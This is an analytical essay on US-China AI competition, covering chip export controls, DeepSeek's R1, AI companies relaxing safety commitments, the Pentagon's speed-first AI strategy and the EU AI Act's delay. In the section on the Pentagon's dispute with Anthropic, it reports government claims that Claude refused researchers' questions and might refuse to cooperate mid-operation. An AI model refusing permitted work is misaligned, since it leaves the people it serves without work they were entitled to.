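NASA could stop after the Apollo 1 fire partly because it was ahead. Since 2022 the United States has tried to stay ahead of China in AI by restricting what China can buy, above all the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Supporters of a lead often add that it gives American companies time to work on safety. That argument holds only if the controls preserve the lead and the companies use the extra time for safety work.

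### What the 2022 rules restricted

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Nvidia and other American companies design the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued controls that Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* (2022) divides into four parts:

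- Exporters needed a licence to sell China the most powerful chips and certain equipment for making them.
- The same applied to many goods that foreign companies made with American technology.
- BIS restricted other exports if they were for Chinese supercomputers or advanced chip factories.
- American citizens and green card holders could no longer support advanced chip development in China without a licence. Ambrose (2022) reported that companies had to suspend some work there immediately.

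The rule on foreign goods made the controls far-reaching. *United States Announces Export Controls* explains that every high-end chip in the world has some connection to the United States, and that China had no substitutes of the same quality.

The ban covered chips that met two conditions. The first was a high enough processing score, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which matters because training spreads the work over many chips.

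Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the purpose three weeks earlier in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* described the controls as an attempt to slow Chinese development dramatically, or even freeze it. Sullivan also praised recent controls on Russia for showing that such measures could weaken an adversary's army over time. Chinese officials who read the speech had good reason to think that no particular lead would satisfy the United States, and a security dilemma usually begins with this kind of belief.

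### From the largest possible lead to a managed one

Nvidia soon got round the second condition by selling China the H800, which processed data as fast as its best chip but had slower links to other chips. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by dropping the condition on links. According to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), a chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and packed enough processing power into a small area. The second test stopped companies from selling several small chips in place of one large one. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a much lower score but plenty of fast memory, so it was good at running trained models. In December 2024 BIS added fast memory and more chip-making equipment to its list, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

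| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Could Chinese companies buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Not without a licence since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | Yes, until April 2025, and again from that summer with a licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | With a licence, case by case, since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | No |

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have extended the controls to most of the world, with close allies free to buy chips and most other countries facing limits. It also covered the trained parameters of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

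It then blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed with Nvidia that the government would receive 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has between six and seven times the H20's processing score. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number that go to users in the United States, and they may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before export to check how powerful the chips are, but this testing does not cover the safety of AI systems.

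Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a press release that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). BIS also wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States. That aim is much weaker than seeking the largest possible lead, and fairly close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

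In November 2026 the government tightened the rules again. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in data centres in South-East Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China but did not clearly cover renting. BIS had even advised cloud companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

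Since 19 November, the new rule has required exporters to get a licence if they know a foreign data centre will provide more than 12 million points of processing power to companies based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that if a data centre will not identify its customers, BIS presumes the exporter knows. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS suspects chips sent there may end up in China. The new rule also formally ended the diffusion rule.

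BIS will still consider applications from these data centres case by case, so it could approve many of them. Officials disagree about how strict to be. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and WilmerHale sees their authorship as evidence of a split between agencies. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) notes that the rule came out in the week of a planned presidential visit to China.

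### DeepSeek's R1

The best-known test of the controls came on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. DeepSeek published its method and let anyone download R1.

DeepSeek started with V3, a general model it had released a month earlier, and gave it problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check. Training rewarded correct answers, and the model came to write longer solutions and correct its own mistakes. An experimental version trained only in this way improved from 16 to 71 per cent on a difficult American school mathematics competition. In DeepSeek's own tests, the finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek also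 charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price.

Newspapers often reported that R1 had cost under $6 million. That figure was for V3's final training run, which used 2.79 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and DeepSeek pointed out that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The company later put the extra training for R1 at about $294,000. The V3 run used 2,048 H800s for about eight weeks, and buying those chips at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. DeepSeek's training was cheap, but comparing the cost of one run with an American company's whole budget greatly exaggerates how cheap it was.

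R1 was weak evidence against the controls, because DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. But it showed that the 2022 rule had a large loophole, and that a ban takes years to have its full effect because companies keep using the chips they already own. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre could still have 750 chips of the kind used for V3 without a licence, enough to repeat V3's final training run in about five months.

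Each side found support for its own view in R1. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and critics of the controls concluded that they had failed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that DeepSeek's savings were in line with the general fall in AI costs and that the controls now mattered more. In China, the government treated DeepSeek as a national success, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting of business leaders with President Xi Jinping. But Liang had said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, was his company's problem.

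### How long is the lead?

Even for R1, the lag can be measured in more than one way. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), an article for Lawfare, the law professors Arbel and Tokson count four months from o1 to R1, starting from the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024. The version that DeepSeek matched in its tests came out in December, about five weeks before R1. OpenAI had been working on o1 for some time before anyone outside the company saw it, so DeepSeek's lag behind OpenAI's internal research was longer than either figure.

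The research organisation Epoch AI has measured the lag over a longer period, by calculating how long the best Chinese model took to match an American model's earlier score on an index that combines many tests. At the start of 2026 it put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to 14. Comparisons between open-weight and closed models give different results, because some open-weight models are American or European and some Chinese models are closed.

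Stanford University's AI Index uses a ranking in which people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. By this measure, the best American model was about 9 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024, but only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Chinese models could still be several months behind, because two models can write equally pleasant answers to everyday questions even if only one can finish a long programming project. The harder tasks matter more for military or safety purposes.

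None of these figures measures how many copies of a model each country can run. If an American and a Chinese model were equally good, but the United States had five times as many chips, it could run five times as many copies to write code for the next model. Chip controls may therefore preserve an American lead in quantity that comparisons between individual models miss.

### Does knowledge leak too fast?

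Arbel and Tokson think that a leader in AI cannot get far ahead, because its discoveries spread too quickly. They describe several ways in which this happens:

- Companies publish their research. Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.
- They release their models. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a model by the American company Meta, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques.
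- Rivals train their own models on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- A successful product shows rivals which idea is worth pursuing. Researchers had long suspected that giving a model more time to think would help, and o1 confirmed it.

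The evidence on distillation calls for some caution, partly because Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls. Arbel and Tokson also mention that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, but a model could learn to do this from ChatGPT conversations posted online. The o1 case is stronger because OpenAI kept its method secret and DeepSeek still produced a similar model within months.

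If a leader's discoveries help its rivals this much, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rivals. Gan's model of competing countries includes the same effect. But this implies only that a lead is short. A country that depends on copying stays behind as long as the leader keeps advancing, and R1's arrival four months after o1 did not put China ahead.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the smallest circuits on chips. Such leads depend on factories, capital and skills that engineers learn on the job, none of which a rival can download. The chip controls target the part of AI that depends on these things. Arbel and Tokson reply that the reasoning model o1 shifted competition towards better algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate with fewer chips. Their reply is only partly convincing, because a reasoning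 model writes much more before it answers and so needs more computing power for each use.

They also doubt that AI able to improve itself would give its owner a permanent lead, since progress usually runs into diminishing returns and then shortages of chips and electricity. China can build power stations faster than the United States. In 2024 it added generating capacity equal to roughly a third of the entire American grid's, though they write that it added more than the whole grid has.

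### Do controls slow China or spur it?

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* sets out the critics' case. Before the controls, Chinese chip designers could not match Nvidia, so they had few customers and could not earn enough to catch up. By shutting Nvidia out of China, the United States sent Nvidia's customers there, and their money, to these designers. Scarce chips also give Chinese companies a reason to make their models more efficient.

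But the Chinese government already wanted its own chip industry. Its 2017 AI plan named high-end chips as a weakness, five years before the controls. Once they took effect, private companies, which had preferred Nvidia's products, also needed a Chinese supplier.

Chinese companies' efforts to get American chips suggest that domestic ones are not yet good enough. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the unproven claim that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. But according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have been able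 to buy Blackwells without a licence for 18 months, until BIS clarified the rules in May 2026. Trump administration officials dispute that this gap existed.

This makes it hard to judge the controls by the size of the lead. A seven-month lag might have been three months without them, or the same because so many chips got through. The controls have probably slowed China's large-scale use of AI more than the development of its best models, since a company can gather its scarce chips for one training run but needs far more to serve millions of customers. Over ten years the critics may prove right, if Chinese chips become good enough to make the controls irrelevant.

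### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to "cash in" part of its lead when AI became dangerous. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a longer lead allows more safety, but a real leader might not use its lead this way.

OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, released it in March 2023, and reported that it had spent six months making the model safer and better at following its makers' intentions. No rival had released anything comparable, so the company could wait. But part of this work also made GPT-4 a better product, which OpenAI would have wanted anyway.

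The lead over China has given American companies less freedom to slow down than its length suggests, because their closest rivals are also American. A company seven months ahead of DeepSeek may be only weeks ahead of another American company, and Arbel and Tokson note that the leading laboratories change places almost monthly. A company that spent three months on extra tests would still be ahead of China but might fall behind an American rival. Only an agreement among the American companies, or a rule that bound all of them, would let them use the lead over China for such tests.

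The American government has not imposed such a rule. As Arbel and Tokson recount, Trump cancelled Biden's basic safety reporting requirements when he returned to office in January 2025, and his officials have cited competition with China as a reason to regulate AI less. The United States was ahead throughout, but the government hurried because it treated its lead as something it might lose.

Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner's plan because it works only if the American government cares about safety, and because it assumes that China would not attack first and would later accept American terms. They also warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator come to power in the United States.

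Aschenbrenner could reply that it is too early to use the lead, because he meant it for the time when AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. Waiting makes sense if the danger is still small, but somebody would have to recognise the right moment, and stopping would be hardest when the goal seemed closest. Amodei's proposal of September 2026, which pairs slower development with tighter chip controls, would use part of the lead earlier.

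### What China is trying to do

How dangerous it would be for the United States to give up some of its lead depends partly on whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Most of China's official plans are about getting AI widely used. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, calls for AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan sets no date for building AGI or superintelligence.

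Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's decision to publish R1 fits their view, since a government that believed R1 was a step towards world domination would probably not have let the company give it away. They also note that much of the American lobbying about a race comes from technology companies, which gain if the government fears China. In earlier arms races, too, groups that had inside information and stood to gain from more weapons exaggerated foreign threats.

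Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the official plans. Liang has said DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Wu's speech was partly an advertisement for Alibaba's cloud services. But similar statements by American executives are a large part of the evidence that the United States is racing, and it would be inconsistent to take only one country's executives seriously.

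China might also have a secret project that is missing from its public plans. A large one would need many chips, which would be hard to hide while China is short of them. The shortage also makes China's intentions difficult to judge. A country with too few chips to compete at the frontier has good reason to concentrate on applications, whatever its leaders would prefer, so China's present caution may partly result from the export controls.

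## Changed safety commitments at AI companies and the Pentagon

A national lead does not make AI safer if the companies that hold it relax their own rules. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each rewrote a published commitment about the risks or uses they would accept. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its staff to accept more risk from AI to move faster. The reasons all four gave help show whether they were worried about commercial rivals or foreign states.

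### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, an American military AI project. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the company did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its promise not to use AI for weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reports that the old principles listed weapons and other technologies likely to cause overall harm under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". The new text, quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights. A breach is now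 much harder to prove, because critics would have to show that oversight was not "appropriate" rather than simply point to a weapon.

Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote in a blog post that there was a "global competition" for "AI leadership" (Fortune, 2025) and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also wrote that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018 (Bicheno, 2025, *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*). Their main reason was therefore competition between states, though these passages name no country. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the post barely mentioned the removal.

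Dropping the pledge also reopened the military market to Google. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from Google, xAI and six other technology companies on its classified systems. A company that only wanted the contracts would have made the same change, so the change doesn't show whether Google's executives sincerely want democracies to lead in AI. It affected what Google was willing to build, and isn't evidence that Google tested anything less carefully.

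### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that if another developer of frontier models released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause would apply equally to an American rival and a Chinese one.

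Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to make tests for political disinformation optional. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because increases that each company considers small can add up. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 5 per cent chance of a disaster, and a company that relaxes its own safeguards adds half a percentage point. That company could call its contribution small, but if four companies each add this much, the chance of disaster rises to about 7 per cent.

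Anthropic had gone further than this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The last version with this commitment, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), covers a case in which a model needs stronger protection against theft and the company cannot yet provide it. Anthropic wrote that if a new model in training was at least as capable as that one, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

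Even then, a footnote to the promise allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, made the exception into the general approach. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic's argument was about other AI developers and mentioned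 no foreign state. The company conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", so it relaxed its promise in anticipation of what rivals might do.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
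- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a promise to stop would be most valuable but would put the company at the greatest disadvantage. The conditions are also hard to meet. Arbel and Tokson observed that the leading laboratories change places almost monthly, so a clear lead would be unusual. If Anthropic had four competitors, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of having strong protections, the chance that all four had them would be 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

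### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic (2026) defended the new version by reviewing what the old one had achieved. The company had hoped firm requirements would push its staff to build safeguards, and says they did. It developed filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and introduced its stronger protections in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

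Anthropic had also expected its danger thresholds to persuade others to act, but they mostly did not. Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not use the results to show that the risk was high either. Governments moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness and growth. The company also doubted that it could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

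A company with an impossible requirement can stop for good, quietly define the requirement so that it is easy to meet, or drop it openly. Anthropic rejected the second option as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and dropping the requirement openly was better. But the case for dropping a requirement is much weaker when one company can manage the protections alone. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it expected to keep meeting its industry-wide recommendations on less advanced chemical and biological weapons and on sabotage by AI systems. It could have kept a firm promise to stop if it failed to meet those.

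Most of the company's new commitments concern disclosure. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on the goals in it, such as research into much stronger security. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If the company relies on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company must review any report that both covers a highly capable model and leaves out important details.

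Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. According to its record of the changes, the April version states more clearly that the company can pause whenever it sees fit. Another revision let the trust request outside reviews. A July revision reduced internal scrutiny. Anthropic had promised to show the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

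A company may still choose to pause, and AI companies did halt some of their work later in 2026. But an employee who wants to delay a launch is in a weaker position than before, because a missing safeguard that could have blocked the launch under the old policy may now only lead to an embarrassing disclosure in a report. That disclosure helps if customers, regulators or journalists react to it.

### Less time to test

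Miles Brundage argues in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that commercial pressure already makes companies cut corners, including on testing. The Decoder's article on OpenAI's new framework cited press reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which it had reviewed for six months. This fits Brundage's argument, because OpenAI had far more competition in 2025 than when it was preparing GPT-4.

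A shorter review is not always worse. OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on automated tests backed up by more detailed reviews, and a computer can run tests in a day that might take people weeks. A fair comparison would count the tests, the people and the problems found, as well as the days. But some faults take time to find however many testers there are, because people have to invent new ways of misusing a model.

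Anthropic's experience shows how speed can weaken testing even when no tests are skipped. Its first policy required a full set of evaluations every three months. Anthropic later extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to test often but less thoroughly. The company also supported a long laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biological work. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

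This problem affects careful companies too. If a trial takes nine months and a new model appears every four months, the results will always be for a model at least two generations old. A company could wait for the results, but it would lose customers to any rival that did not. So Brundage is probably right about the pressure, although these examples are clearer evidence of a loss of knowledge than of anyone knowingly skipping a precaution.

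### The Pentagon's strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, was much blunter about trading safety for speed. In an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. They had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. He also did not estimate either risk.

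His instructions follow from that judgement:

- The newest AI models should be in use within 30 days of their public release, and the Pentagon should choose suppliers largely on whether they can make this possible.
- Staff should remove "blockers", among which he lists "test and evaluation and certification" as well as slow contracting and hiring.
- A Barrier Removal Board, meeting monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
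- Officials should approach decisions about risk "as if we were at war".

The Pentagon would have to obtain a model, test it for military work and install it within thirty days, the same amount of time Anthropic gives outside experts to comment on one of its Risk Reports. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast the main projects deploy AI, and separate measures of how much people use it and how much it helps. The unclassified text of his order does not require any measure of errors or accidents.

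This is the clearest government statement described so far that a state should give up safety margin because it is in a race. It is an instruction, though, and does not show that anyone has yet fielded an unsafe system. Tests required by statute remain, and the board might mostly waive pointless paperwork. But the new board gives power to people whose job is to remove obstacles, whereas Admiral Rickover's reactor programme moved fast while giving the person responsible for safety the power to resist pressure.

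Hegseth cited foreign "adversaries" as his reason but named no country. He also wrote that the United States was ahead and had to build on its lead. The country was therefore lowering its safety margin to avoid falling behind later.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The memorandum also required every new contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic's Claude models were already on classified networks, and in July 2025 the company had been one of four to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, one for fully autonomous weapons and one for mass surveillance of Americans. As Harris and Cho quote the company, it did not believe that today's models were "reliable enough" for such weapons, and it considered such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Only the weapons exception is about accidents. It limits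 the risk that is accepted, and the Pentagon wanted it removed.

After negotiations failed, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The designation lets the government bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had taken effect on 24 February, but the timing alone is no reason to think that the Pentagon caused the change in policy. The policy covers catastrophic risks, while the two exceptions were contract terms.

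Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the designation under one of these laws was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon may still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but may not punish the company for refusing its demands and criticising it in public.

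On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found "ample support" for it. The government had argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had once objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought this evidence made the fear reasonable and that the law did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law did require hostile intent.

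Anthropic replied that it was not a security risk and that the government had milder options. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority was satisfied that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

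Both sides worried about reliability, the Pentagon because Claude might refuse an order and Anthropic because it might carry one out badly. A government has good reason not to depend on a supplier that may object in the middle of an operation. But that is a stronger reason to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin allowed, than to tell contractors to avoid Anthropic.

Varona (2026) reported on 15 October, in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that Anthropic had asked the appeals court to reconsider. Five days later, 17 former national security officials supported Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* lists among them Jake Sullivan, who had announced the goal of the largest possible lead in chips. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision before doing the required review,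 and that other companies would now hesitate to set safety limits. They also warned that the ruling could make the government lose access to advanced AI while it competes with China. In mid-November the designation under the second law was still in force, and Anthropic was still contesting it.

Hegseth cited a race as a reason to demand AI without a supplier's restrictions. The former officials cited competition with China as a reason to tolerate those restrictions, so fear of falling behind does not settle who is right.

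### National rivalry or commerce?

| Change | Rival in the stated reason | Commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Google drops its weapons pledge | Foreign states, none named | Access to military contracts |
| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals | Other AI developers | Freedom to keep up with a rival's release |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Other AI developers | Freedom to keep training and selling models |
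| The Pentagon puts speed first | Foreign adversaries, none named | None of its own |

National competition explains most of the change at the Pentagon, commerce explains most of the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's change reflects a mix of the two. If China had no advanced AI, the Pentagon's memorandum would lose most of its justification. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other, Google and xAI, so they would have almost as much reason to make their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Google would have a weaker public argument but the same interest in defence contracts.

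The Pentagon also turned national competition into commercial pressure, because a supplier that insists on a safety limit can now lose its contract to one that does not. The lost contract was small for Anthropic, which has raised $65 billion in a single funding round, and Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute. The greater risk to Anthropic is that other companies with government contracts may avoid its products for fear of breaking the rules. A smaller company that relied on military work might not be able to afford to lose its contract over a safety limit.

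National competition probably also affected Anthropic's pledge indirectly. The company says it could not follow its strictest recommendations unless its rivals did too. A law could have bound all American developers, but Anthropic found that policymakers had turned their attention to competitiveness, and it cited this shift as one reason for changing the pledge.

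## Regulating AI while fearing to fall behind

A government that could bind all its AI companies by law may hesitate for fear of handicapping them against foreign competitors. If several governments reason this way, they could enter a regulatory race to the bottom, each weakening its rules to keep up with the others until all have less protection than any of them wanted. A weakened rule is part of such a race only if fear of foreign competition caused the change and other governments weakened their own rules in response.

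The European Union (EU) is a good test because it passed a broad AI law in 2024, worried openly about falling behind, and changed the law two years later.

### The Draghi report

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report that the EU's executive had asked him to write. *The future of European competitiveness* (European Commission, 2024) compared Europe mainly with the United States. The gap between American and EU output had grown from about 15 per cent in 2002 to 30 per cent in 2023, and only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. According to Euronews (2024), Draghi also said that about 70 per cent of the foundation models developed since 2017, the large models on which other AI products run, had come from the United States.

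Draghi's main worry about AI was that Europe was adopting it too slowly. He thought Europe could still catch up by using AI in its strong industries, such as cars and medicines. He also rejected the idea that competitiveness was a zero-sum fight for market share.

Draghi put part of the blame on regulation. *Draghi's European Competitiveness Report* (Kirkwood, 2024) quotes his count of around 100 EU technology laws and his complaint that the AI Act put extra requirements on general-purpose models above a certain amount of computing power. ANSA (2024) reports that he said of Europe's privacy and AI laws, "we are killing our companies".

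The AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, so it cannot have caused the gap Draghi described. His report also gives other reasons for Europe's weakness, including scarce venture capital, fragmented national markets and electricity that costs two to three times as much as in the United States. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Kirkwood discusses, also blames the incomplete single market and thinks one European privacy law is easier for companies than 27 national ones. Draghi's argument is stronger for the future, since compliance costs burden a start-up more than Google. But American companies that sell AI in Europe have to follow the Act too.

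In September 2025 Draghi said that the Act's first rules had caused no major complications, but he wanted to pause the next stage "until we better understand the drawbacks", according to the speech in Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025). Sifted describes two earlier open letters calling for a pause, one in June from dozens of start-ups and investors and one a month later from 45 business leaders.

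### A later start for high-risk rules

Draghi wanted the pause for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps the police. The Act requires their makers to manage risks, document how the systems work and make sure people can oversee them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. The original dates below come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), and the current ones from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

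| Rule | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on sexual images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |

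The delay is 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 for products, but its effects can last longer. If a company launches a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling it to other companies without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline. The people most likely to suffer are job applicants, borrowers and others whom a faulty system makes decisions about. These rules were never meant to prevent a loss of control over frontier models.

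### Unfinished standards, lobbying or fear?

EU legislators blamed the delay on technical standards that were not ready and national authorities that did not yet exist. They gave these reasons in the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the numbered paragraphs at the start of the law. A standard sets out in detail how a company can meet a legal duty. Without one, a maker of medical software would have to guess how much human oversight was enough. The legislators mentioned competitiveness in connection with companies that must follow two sets of product rules, but they named no rival state.

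The Commission had been more open about competition when it proposed the law in November 2025. It listed making the EU "a global leader in AI" among the policies behind the proposal. In its factsheet on the wider package, *Simpler EU digital rules and new digital wallets to save billions* (2025), it promised to help EU companies "compete globally". But the Commission, too, gave missing standards as the reason for moving the dates.

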